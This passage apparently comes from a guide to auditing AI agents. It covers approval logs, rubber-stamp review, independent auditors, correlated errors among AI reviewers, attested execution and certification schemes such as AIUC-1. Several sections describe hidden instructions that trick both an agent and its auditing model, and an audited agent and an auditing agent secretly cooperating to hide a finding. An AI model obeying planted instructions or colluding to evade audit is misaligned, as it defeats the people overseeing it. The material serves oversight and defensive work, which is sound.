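A short approval time is more informative than a long one. Nobody can read a ten-page attachment in two seconds, but a request that waited an hour may have sat unopened for most of it. If the log records when the approver opened the request, the auditor should measure from that time.

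The longest unsupervised stretch should be measured in actions as well as time, because a faster model can do more work in fewer minutes. Here the 19 material actions matter more than the 3 hours 40 minutes. They happened on a Saturday, when nobody was at work to stop the agent.

Interventions are the hardest to interpret because a low rate may mean that the agent works well or that nobody is watching. *MatHarness* (2026), a paper about agents for materials research, recommends separating one-time fixes from the oversight that every run needs. Suppose 54 of the 90 interventions were corrections to a faulty template in the first week. The continuing rate is then 36 in 1,500 runs, or 2.4 per hundred. The auditor should exclude the 54 when estimating November's workload but include them when judging how October went.

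Unused permissions don't raise the observed level of autonomy, but they increase the damage the agent could do. The firm should remove those it can't justify, such as access to a payment tool that the agent has never used. Some of the 15 may be for quarterly work that didn't come up in the month checked. CatchBench's check for excess permissions can help decide which to question first.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) proposes dividing the number of mandatory human checkpoints by the number of consequential decisions, a measure similar to the approval share. For an audit, the numerator should include only checkpoints where a person answered. In October, the agent's design required approval of all 1,200 material actions, so counting planned checkpoints would have given 100% instead of 63%.

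### What field studies have found

Anthropic has published probably the most detailed measurements of agents in ordinary use. One part of its study covers 998,481 tool calls sampled from thousands of customers who build their own agents on its public API, but Anthropic couldn't link the calls into complete runs. The other part covers whole sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent. A "turn" lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

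| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median Claude Code turn | About 45 seconds |
| Longest 0.1% of turns | Threshold rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026 |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% for new users; over 40% for users with 750 sessions |
| Turns that users interrupted | 5% for new users; about 9% for experienced users |
| API tool calls with a person apparently involved | 73% |
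| API tool calls that appeared irreversible | 0.8% |

From the third and fourth rows, Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving to monitoring, because they approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. That is plausible, but these users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. The figures also don't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns without an interruption.

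The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper bound because Claude classified the calls and, according to manual checks, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude also couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% of calls for complex ones.

The 0.8% shouldn't reassure the law firm, because software engineering made up nearly half of the API calls and programmers can undo most of their changes. An agent that sends emails will have a higher share of irreversible actions, like the 4.25% in the October example.

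These results are already somewhat dated because the product has changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans have used "auto mode" by default since August. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those it rates as risky, so a person no longer has to approve each one. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend this default to most of its other Claude apps on those plans. Customers could therefore move to a higher level of autonomy without deciding to. Administrators can lock the mode for their organisation, and an auditor should ask for the history of that setting. If the log records an action as "allowed", the auditor should also find out whether a person or the classifier allowed it.

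### When approval becomes routine

Before the change, Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. That could mean the agent rarely asked to do anything harmful, or that users clicked without reading.

The approval rate can't distinguish these explanations. If reviewers never refuse a good request, the refusal rate is

refusal rate = share of bad requests × share of those that reviewers catch

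A refusal rate of 3% could mean that 3% of the agent's requests are bad and reviewers catch them all, or equally that 22% are bad and reviewers catch 13.6% of them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for an experiment they knew only as a coding study. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

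Anthropic ran this study to justify a new default in its own product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and a lawyer who could lose a client might do better. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% suggests that attention declines with repetition, which probably happens in law firms too.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the agent's request for approval gave too little information to judge; some reports involved both. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust.

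Routine approval can also make a declared level false. Hsu and colleagues argue that a claim about an agent's tier fails if the approval logs show that people accept its actions reflexively. On that view, the law firm's agent might not be T2 even for emails, although lawyers approved 95% of them. IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, and looking for individuals whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. An auditor can also check whether people take longer over long attachments than short ones, and whether they refuse fewer requests late in the day. If neither the length nor the content of a request affects the response, the approvals are weak evidence of review.

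Planted requests are the best test, because the auditor knows which ones reviewers should refuse. The firm could have the agent ask to send harmless files to wrong addresses that the firm controls. Suppose it plants 40 requests over three months and the reviewing lawyers refuse 10. The catch rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 40%, and even 40% is poor. The auditor should also count refusals of legitimate requests, since a reviewer who refuses everything would catch all 40. The results should go to the people who design the approval step before anyone uses them to discipline a lawyer, because a confusing screen may have caused the misses.

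### Approving in batches

Asking for more approvals would probably make the problem worse. Anthropic argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It would rather make sure that people can monitor an agent and intervene when it matters.

Supervising an agent by interrupting it works better for programmers than for lawyers. A programmer can test code before releasing it and undo many mistakes afterwards, but a lawyer who interrupts an agent after it has emailed a newspaper is too late to stop the email. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take considerable effort, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

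A compromise is to approve a limited batch or plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that already do this, such as Devin, a programming agent that asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code. Policy P-7 in the March example also allows batch approval.

At the October median of six seconds, 480 separate email approvals take 48 minutes. If the agent groups the emails into 96 batches of five, each for one recipient, a lawyer can spend 30 seconds on each batch in the same total time. The lawyer would check each address once instead of five times, and could see which documents were going out together. Seeing them together matters because a series of harmless requests can add up to something the firm prohibits. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with an approval screen that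 links each request to earlier actions and their combined consequences.

Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans but 3% of individual requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign of closer scrutiny, though users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Nobody planted dangerous plans to test how many of them users would catch.

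Batch approval also makes each mistake more serious, since one careless click could send five files to the wrong person. The grant should therefore expire soon and list the recipient and every file, and the mail gateway should reject anything not listed. The law firm could reasonably require separate approval for deletions and for the first email to a new address, allow batch approval for known recipients, and let the agent make reversible edits without approval. The vendor should then declare T2 for emails and deletions and T3 for edits, provided the agent asks for help when it is unsure about an edit.

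## Judging how independent the auditor is

Few law firms have staff who can test a hash chain or regrade a vendor's test runs, so a firm will probably hire an auditor or accept a report from one the vendor hired. Either way, the firm needs to know whether the auditor had a reason to overlook problems and whether the auditor's tools and evidence could have revealed them.

### Who appoints, pays and dismisses the auditor

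In ordinary auditing, independence means the auditor has no interests or relationships that could compromise their judgment. It depends largely on who chooses the auditor, who pays and who can end the engagement. If the vendor controls all three, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

Brundage and colleagues think an auditor's pay should never depend on the result. They don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work, so they would also limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor who earns $4 million a year, $1 million of it from the law firm's vendor, would be well over the limit at 25%. The limit may have to be higher for auditors of frontier models, because there are few developers to audit.

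An auditor's other business with the company it audits also matters. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first "embedded evaluator", an outside assessor who works inside the company. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

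Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's own criteria, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A consultancy as large as Accenture could probably meet those criteria but fail the test in the letter. A customer who reads that an auditor is "independent" should therefore ask whose definition the vendor used.

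The law firm can avoid most of these problems by appointing and paying the auditor itself. But the firm's own staff may have let the agent email any domain or ignored an approval screen, and an auditor who wants to keep the firm as a client may then prefer to blame the vendor.

### Three grades instead of a yes or no

Agents raise two further questions. The first is whether an AI model used by the auditor to read the agent's runs shares the agent's weaknesses. A hidden instruction that tricks the agent may well trick the auditor's model too if both are built on the same model. The second is who could have altered the records before the auditor saw them.

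In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of these points, which they call the principal, substrate and evidence axes.

| Grade | Principal: who controls the auditor | Substrate: what the auditing AI shares with the agent | Evidence: what the records are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model family and version, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
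| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, with a different model version | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | At most a cloud service | Signed records with checkpoints that an outside witness holds |
| 3 | An outside body, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No learned component; the auditor also gets the data by a separate route | Signed and witnessed records from attested execution |

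The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator gets 3 for principal, but the audit gets 0 overall if the auditor runs the same model as the agent and relies on the agent's own account. The argument for this rule is that anyone who wants an undeserved good report needs to defeat only one of the three protections. For example, even an honest auditor can't report a change to the log that left no trace.

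The substrate grade applies only to the AI in the audit. A check that a person repeats by hand counts as grade 3. A simple program that compares the agent log with the mail gateway's log shares no model with the agent either. The program and the agent can still share a faulty connection to the data, or a mistake by someone who wrote the rules for both.

### Why nine model reviewers can count as two

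An auditor might try to make up for one model's blind spots by using several models. This works poorly if they make the same mistakes. The usual formula for the number of independent opinions in a group is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reviewers and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always err together. For nine reviewers with a correlation of 0.44,

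9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52 ≈ 2.0

Adding reviewers barely helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, which is about 2.3 here.

The figure of two comes from an experiment in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority answer of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes. (Ghanem and Al-Bander got 0.44 by working backwards from "about two".) All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time.

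Even unanimous agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was correct 91% of the time, compared with over 99.9% for independent judges of similar accuracy. Human annotators' errors also overlapped, but less, leaving 5.8 effective votes.

The same correlation matters when one AI checks another. Suppose an agent and an auditing model each miss 10% of faults. The probability that both miss a fault is

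p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.44 × 0.09 ≈ 5%

So the auditing model would miss about half of the faults that the agent had missed, compared with a tenth if their errors were independent.

Nobody has measured this correlation for audits of agents. Judging sentences is a different task from finding an unapproved email, so the overlap in errors could be larger or smaller. But the experiment shows that models from different companies can share many errors, so the law firm shouldn't give much weight to a report that "five AI reviewers agreed". One person reading a random sample of the same runs would probably add more than a sixth model.

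### Attested execution

Evidence of grade 2 has one remaining weakness. A provider can't change a record after an outside witness has stored a checkpoint, but it can write a false record first and then sign it. Attested execution is meant to prevent this. The agent runs in a protected part of a processor, and the hardware signs a report with a fingerprint of the code and configuration that ran. An auditor checks the records in this order:

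1. Compare the fingerprint in the hardware's report with the published fingerprint of the agent's code and configuration.
2. Confirm that the key that signed the agent's records belongs to that report, so that only the attested code could have used it.
3. Check the signature on each record, and use the witness's checkpoints to confirm that the record is in the log and that nobody has rewritten the log.
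4. Repeat the checks with tools from a different vendor, and report any difference as a finding.

The whole audit gets the evidence grade of the weakest record the opinion depends on. If the auditor has attested records of every email but only an ordinary provider log of the approvals, a conclusion about approved emails gets grade 1.

Attestation proves which code ran, but not that the code behaved well. An attested agent can still send client files to a newspaper, though there would be a reliable record that it did. Someone who compromises the secure hardware can also defeat the attestation. And if the agent's account can send email outside the attested software, the firm still needs logs from a second system, such as its mail gateway, to find out.

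### Records must state what they cover

A genuine, unaltered record can still mislead if it covers less than the reader thinks. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of Certisyn, a company that records the contents of public web pages and applied the three grades to its own records. It had made 4,734 observations of 3,413 addresses and had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, the software had read exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. The other 8 were compressed pages cut off at the limit.

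The software had computed a correct hash of each reading. Certisyn could have signed the hash, arranged for it to be witnessed, attested it and earned the top evidence grade, but the hash would still have been evidence only about the first part of the page.

Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every record that an opinion depends on to state three things:

- whether the observation finished
- which population it came from
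- what the observer excluded, and why

If these are missing from a record, the auditor may use it only for the part that someone observed. This statement stays separate from the evidence grade, because a record's completeness doesn't determine whether it is true or authentic.

The same problem could easily arise with an agent's log. Suppose the vendor's export stops at 10,000 rows and the law firm's agent reached that number on 22 June. A file with exactly 10,000 rows should make any auditor suspect that it is incomplete. Even if every entry is authentic, an auditor who finds no unapproved emails in the file can report only on the period up to 22 June.

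### The seven steps

The protocol produces the three grades as part of the audit:

1. **List what is under audit.** Record the agent's identities, tools, permissions and memory, and the systems it acts on. Do the same for any agent that the auditor uses.
2. **Map control and payment.** Record who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party. This determines the principal grade.
3. **Compare the components.** Record the models, tools, guardrails and hosting on both sides. This determines the substrate grade, which can't exceed 1 if either side withholds the information.
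4. **Grade the evidence.** For each record, establish who could have altered it and what it covers.
5. **Test the agent's behaviour.** Try attacks and difficult scenarios, using an auditing system that is not identical to the agent's.
6. **Decide.** A named person, who must be free to withhold the opinion, signs it. AI may gather evidence and suggest findings, but it can't issue the opinion.
7. **Report.** Publish the opinion with all three grades and the share of records that state their coverage. If anyone has measured how many faults the auditor detects, publish that figure together with the false-alarm rate.

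Step 3 concerns the configuration that was running, which may differ from the one in the documentation. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules not loaded, without any warning. An auditor who recorded only the package's name and version would have listed protections that weren't active.

The signature in step 6 shows who is responsible for the audit, and it may also improve the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues cite financial auditing research which found that results improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings.

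### The procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an imaginary agent that compares purchase orders, invoices and delivery receipts and reports anything that doesn't match. They consider four faults:

- A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent suppress a warning.
- The agent misses a duplicate invoice with altered payment details.
- An operator rewrites the agent's log afterwards.
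- The audited agent and the auditing agent secretly cooperate to hide a finding.

In one version, the company's internal audit team uses a second agent from the same model family to repeat the matching, and relies on the provider's ordinary logs. This audit's grades are 1 for principal, 0 for substrate and 1 for evidence. According to the model, it finds and reports 5.9% of the hidden instructions and duplicate invoices that the first agent missed, but finds none of the rewritten logs or secret cooperation.

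The 5.9% is not a measurement. It follows from values that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed:

1. The agent misses 10% of faults, or 100 in 1,000.
2. The second agent has the same overall miss rate, and 90% of its misses have a cause that it shares with the first. It therefore also misses 90 of the 100.
3. It catches nearly all of the other 10, or 9.9 on average.
4. The internal team reports a fault that the second agent has caught with a probability of 0.6, and 0.6 × 9.9 ≈ 5.9.

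If the shared 90% varies between 80% and 95%, and the 0.6 between 0.4 and 0.8, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The result for the other two faults is zero whatever these numbers are, because such faults are assumed to leave no usable trace in a log that the provider can rewrite.

The model gives these results for other arrangements, again from assumed values:

| Audit | Grades (principal, substrate, evidence) | Average detection over the four faults | Detection of the hardest fault |
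|---|---|---|---|
| The agent certifies itself | 0, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, same model family, provider logs | 1, 0, 1 | 3.0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, witnessed records | 2, 0, 2 | 29.2% | 8.9% |
| Auditor appointed by a regulator, different AI, provider logs | 3, 3, 1 | 46.5% | 0% |
| Internal team, different AI, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 55.8% | 51.6% |
| Outside firm, different AI, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 83.7% | 77.3% |

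For a buyer, the most interesting comparison is between an outside firm that uses the same model family as the agent and an internal team that uses different AI. The outside firm looks more independent and costs more, but detects far less in the model. That is believable, because a separate reporting line doesn't help an auditing model notice an instruction that tricks both it and the agent. The size of the gap is uncertain, since the internal team's detection rate falls from 51.6% to 30.6% under a more cautious assumption about the different AI.

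### How far the model can be trusted

The model leaves out the human auditors' own work and includes only the chance that they report what the second agent finds. A real audit team that checked invoices itself could do much better than 5.9%, so that figure doesn't measure the performance of internal audit.

The model also includes no penalty for false alarms and assumes that vendors disclose their components truthfully. Attested execution adds nothing to the results, because none of the four faults requires it. When Ghanem and Al-Bander add a fifth fault, a provider that fabricates records before committing them, every audit with an evidence grade below 3 scores zero on its hardest fault.

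Taiko Toeda repeated the calculations and found a weakness in their claims about large panels. The correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how many faults all the reviewers miss. Two models can fit the same pairwise figures, yet nine reviewers all miss 4.6% of faults in one and only 0.9% in the other. Researchers would have to test groups of at least three to tell which model is closer to the truth.

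Taking the lowest of the three grades as the overall grade works better than averaging them, but it can give a lower grade to an audit that detects more. The average overstates the model's protection against the hardest fault in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 27% for the lowest grade. However, an internal audit with grades 1, 3 and 3 gets an overall 1 and detects 51.6% of the hardest fault, while one with grades 2, 2 and 2 gets an overall 2 and detects 45.8%. A customer should therefore ask for all three grades. Multiplying them predicts detection slightly better than taking the lowest, but the product doesn't show which part of the audit is weak.

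Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that researchers test the grades by planting known faults in agents and having auditors of different grades look for them. Until someone does this, the grades are most useful as a list of questions. Auditors who grade themselves can also be too generous. Certisyn gave itself a 2 for principal and a 2 for evidence, but it did so in a self-assessment, which counts only as a grade 0 audit.

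### Four levels of assurance

The evidence grade describes whether someone could have faked the records, not how much the auditor saw. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier model developers. The levels depend mainly on access and time.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | No glaring problems in one system; the auditor relies heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
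| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Partial access to systems' internals; samples of logs; internal safety documents; staff interviews | Most conclusions rest on direct evidence; the auditor assumes that samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant communications; authority to examine anything | Most concealment would come to light, but perhaps not collusion or sabotaged monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
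| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several teams | Even determined deception would probably fail, unless the method was completely new | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with substantial investment. Several co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but may also benefit from demand for it.

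Independence requirements rise with the level. AAL-1 needs only standard disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods for people who move between the auditor and the company, and requires the auditor to have a broader client base. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

The vendor of a document agent is unlikely to spend $300,000 on an audit, but its auditor can still disclose the same facts. The law firm would learn a lot more from "We spent three weeks, saw only what the vendor selected and took its description of the approval step on trust" than from "independently audited".

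### What developers want from outside assessors

Developers see a smaller role for outsiders. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, describes outside assessments as a complement to internal safety work and not a replacement for it. It gives them three possible functions:

- **Confirmation:** the assessor repeats the developer's tests or reviews its methods and reasoning.
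- **Robustness:** the assessor tests the model with different methods, including attacks on its safeguards.
- **Supplementation:** the assessor lends the developer expertise or staff that it lacks.

A customer should find out which of these a vendor means by "third-party assessment". A biologist who helps a developer design a test does useful work but isn't checking the developer's claims. Confirmation is closest to an audit, and can reveal coding errors and scores that change with small differences in wording. But a reviewer who only reads the documents won't see how the system behaves in use.

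The Forum recommends giving assessors the minimum information necessary, to protect assets such as model weights and training data. Brundage and colleagues propose that access depend on the risk and the level of assurance, up to the authority to examine anything. The developers' concern about theft is legitimate, but secure rooms and company laptops can deal with much of it. If the developer alone decides what is "necessary", it can withhold the most important evidence from an auditor.

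The two also disagree about internal staff. The Forum accepts that sufficiently independent internal staff can sometimes carry out open-ended assessments, while Brundage and colleagues don't consider an internal team independent enough to give credible assurance on its own. A developer could therefore follow the Forum's report closely and still have no outside audit as Brundage and colleagues define it.

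### Who has to appoint an outside auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent third-party safety audits of frontier models. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

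The duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and public reports. The main terms are:

- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor.
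- The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises.
- The report lists the people involved, their conflicts of interest, the methods and any material failures to comply. The lead auditor signs it.
- The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.
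- Failing to have an audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

On the scale of Ghanem and Al-Bander, such an auditor would score 2 for principal. The Act has no requirements for the auditor's AI tools or for tamper-evident records, so the other two grades could be 0. It doesn't define "financial interest" either, so people could dispute whether a partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture counts as one. A developer may be able to comply through equivalent federal rules instead, if the state designates any.

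Older rules have the same gap. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it defines an independent auditor only by the auditor's relationships.

At the federal level the commitments are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page accord with President Trump. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside assessment and oversight by the board. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called the standards "morally binding".

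The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes a provision that calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The provision doesn't define "independent".

The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with administration officials on 3 December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they will each form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then. Stan (2026) reported on the plan in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* on 6 December, before the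 hiring deadline.

The word "monitor" matters because an auditor who watches the models every day would need someone else to audit that work, as the law firm's live reader would. Some companies may also meet the deadline with assessors they already use. When Anthropic announced METR's access in October, it cited its pledge under the accord and named SecureBio and Accenture as other evaluators.

None of this gives the law firm an auditor for its document agent. Its vendor probably doesn't train frontier models, and the Illinois audits cover compliance with rules on catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They wouldn't cover an email to a newspaper. The firm needs a clause in its own contract that lets it appoint an auditor, gives that auditor access to the harness code and traces, and requires the vendor to disclose which models it uses,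 so that the auditor can choose different ones.

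## What certificates and audit reports tell a customer

A vendor that doesn't want to open its logs may send the law firm a certificate or an audit report instead. That can be a reasonable answer, since few vendors could cope with a separate audit by every customer. The firm then has to find out what the assessor examined. These are the four schemes it is most likely to meet:

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who issues the result | How long it holds | Does anyone test the agent? |
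|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A company's controls over its information systems | A licensed accounting firm, as a report with an opinion | Type 1 covers a single date and Type 2 a past period, often 3 to 12 months; customers usually expect a new report every year | Not necessarily |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's policies, responsibilities and processes for managing AI | A certification body | Normally three years, with yearly check-ups | Not necessarily |
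| AIUC-1 | Particular agents and the controls around them | AIUC, the company behind the standard | A year between audits, with quarterly retests | Yes, AIUC does |
| AI Controls Matrix | Controls at companies that develop, sell or use AI | Nobody has to; it is a list of controls that any assessor can use | No fixed term; one control calls for an independent assessment at least once a year | Not necessarily |

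SOC 2 belongs to the AICPA, the American professional body for accountants. Licensed independent accountants use its criteria to assess an organisation's controls over its information systems (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). The law firm might learn from a SOC 2 report who can change the harness or delete logs, but probably not whether a hidden instruction in a scanned letter can make the agent email a stranger. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, puts such risks outside SOC 2's scope. The AICPA has proposed new criteria and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026), so reports that vendors hand out today use the existing ones.

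An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a vendor's management system, "not a model, not a product", as Nexurion's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* puts it. The standard lists 38 controls. The vendor declares which of them apply to it in a Statement of Applicability, and the certification body samples evidence that the vendor operates those controls. If the vendor left out the control on event logging, the certificate may not show it, so a customer should ask for the Statement of Applicability. Even if the vendor included that control, the standard doesn't prescribe what a log entry must contain.

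The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, with separate audit guidelines for different roles, such as Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). The law firm's vendor is an application provider, so the relevant edition is Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*. Under it, reviewers should obtain reports such as SOC 2, check whether those reports covered AI-specific risks, and look for records of simulated attacks. That makes the matrix a good source of questions. A vendor that claims to be "aligned" with it may have assessed itself, so the firm should ask who did the assessment.

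### How a vendor gets an AIUC-1 certificate

AIUC-1 is the only one of these schemes written for individual agents. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors to build insurance, audits and certification for agents. KPMG, which has had one of its own agents certified, lists Harvey, Cursor and Fin among the other certificate holders. Harvey sells AI to law firms, so a firm like the one in the example could easily come across the certificate.

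Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six domains, and an unofficial index by Adversis is titled *Navigate 51 Requirements Across 6 Principles*. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so the firm should ask which edition the auditor used.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), from the first audit firm to work with the standard, describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. Together with Zeltser and Sensiba (2026), another audit firm, it gives this sequence:

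1. The vendor decides which agents to put forward. Schellman suggests starting with those that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the most harmful possible failures.
2. AIUC's staff gather policies, technical documents and test procedures, and look for gaps. They then work with the vendor to fill the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of adversarial prompts. It looks for invented answers, obedience to hidden instructions, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs.
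4. An audit firm reviews the evidence, including production code, configuration and logs, and writes a report.
5. AIUC issues the certificate.
6. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the vendor has another full audit after a year.

Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant. But AIUC helps the vendor fix its gaps and then tests the result. This creates the same self-review threat as when someone who read a run live later audits it.

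The tests are still an advantage over a review of documents, but customers learn more from them about attacks than about ordinary mistakes. An agent could resist thousands of hostile prompts and then send a client's file to a newspaper because its address book is out of date. Zeltser also advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains, where a vendor can meet some judgement-based requirements with documentation alone.

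### What AIUC-1 requires of logs

Requirement E015 deals with logs. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, a third-party copy of the text, marks E015 as mandatory and divides it into three controls:

| Control | Status | What it covers | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| E015.1 | Core | Recording inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata | Screenshot of the logging code or settings, or sample entries |
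| E015.2 | Core | Retention periods, access controls and removal of sensitive data | Screenshot of the storage settings |
| E015.3 | Supplemental | Tamper-evident records that expose gaps, omissions and reordering | Screenshot or description of hashing, write-once storage or similar |

Tamper-evident storage is therefore optional in this text, so a vendor could satisfy the two core controls with a log that its own engineers can edit. Summaries such as Open Cybersecurity's, which lists tamper-evident storage under E015 without marking it as optional, can give the opposite impression. The text itself calls for "appropriate" retention and gives no minimum.

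A vendor that also meets E015.3 has a better log, but it may still be incomplete because only the vendor writes it. The firm should ask whether the auditor assessed E015.3 and what evidence the auditor saw, since a screenshot of a setting shows how it was configured on one day, but not what was logged. The firm should also check how E015.3 is worded in the edition its vendor used.

### Who accredits the auditors

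AIUC accredits AIUC-1 auditors. Sensiba announced its full accreditation in November 2026 and called AIUC "the accrediting body". AIUC had first accredited the firm provisionally and then observed it auditing Cresta, which sells AI for customer service. According to Sensiba, Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind are also AIUC-1 auditors.

Some secondary pages, including AI Era's *AIUC-1*, connect ANAB, an American body that accredits certifiers, with AIUC-1. ANAB accredited Schellman and Sensiba for ISO/IEC 42001, not AIUC-1. The confusion may come from Schellman's announcement, in which its chief executive mentioned that accreditation and AIUC-1 in the same sentence.

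It matters to a buyer who approves the auditors. ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the competence, impartiality and methods of auditors at firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, as ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* explains. An accreditation body such as ANAB doesn't sell the certificates. With AIUC-1, the company that decides who may audit agents also earns more when it certifies more of them.

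In October 2026 the AICPA, which represents accountants, announced a joint offering with AIUC that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). The two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). A customer who receives the combined package should find out which conclusions rest on the accountant's work and which on AIUC's tests.

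### Zeltser's objections and AIUC's reply

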